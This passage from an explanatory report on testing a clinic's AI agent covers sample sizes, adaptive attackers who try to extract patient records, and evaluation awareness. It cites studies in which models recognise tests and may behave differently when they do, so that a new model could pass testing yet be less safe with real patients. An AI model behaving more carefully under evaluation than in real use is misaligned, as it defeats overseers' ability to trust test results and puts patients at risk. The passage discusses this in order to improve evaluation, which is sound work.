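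The five changes take 4,455 runs in all, compared with 11,525 if the clinic used the largest set every time. If all five arrived in the same month, the clinic could test the final configuration once with about 3,500 runs, including the new tests for write access and the pharmacy. This would catch problems the changes cause together, but if the agent failed, the clinic wouldn't know which change to reverse.

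### What more runs cannot settle

To show that a severe failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations, the clinic would need about 300,000 test runs without one, and it would have to repeat them after every change that could affect the claim. For harms that serious, the clinic would do better to enforce a limit outside the model than to run a larger test.

**Adaptive attackers.** The 3/*n* bound applies to messages like those in the test, but an attacker looks for messages that work. In the chemistry tests of Lee and colleagues, sending more direct requests would not have shown how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. Evidence that an agent resists attackers has to include how hard testers tried to break it, for example that two experienced testers spent a week on the new version and found no way to extract a record. Replaying last year's attacks gives weaker evidence, since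 the change may have made possible an attack that nobody had reason to try before.

**Models that recognize a test.** *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests of safety or ability from real use in 746 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model did best.

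This measures whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether recognizing one changes their behavior. The evidence on behavior is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), altering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-relevant behavior in some experiments, but in different directions for different models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

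Comparing two versions solves the problem only if recognizing the test changes both versions' behavior equally. If the clinic switches to a newer model that is better at spotting tests and behaves more carefully when it does, the new version could pass a non-inferiority test while being less safe with real patients than the old one. More runs wouldn't correct this error and would make the clinic more confident in the wrong result.

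Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily a model can recognize a test as a test, alongside the test's results. The clinic could mix its test messages with real ones from consenting patients, ask the new model to tell them apart, and rewrite the tests that stand out. This check depends on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues also had to assume.
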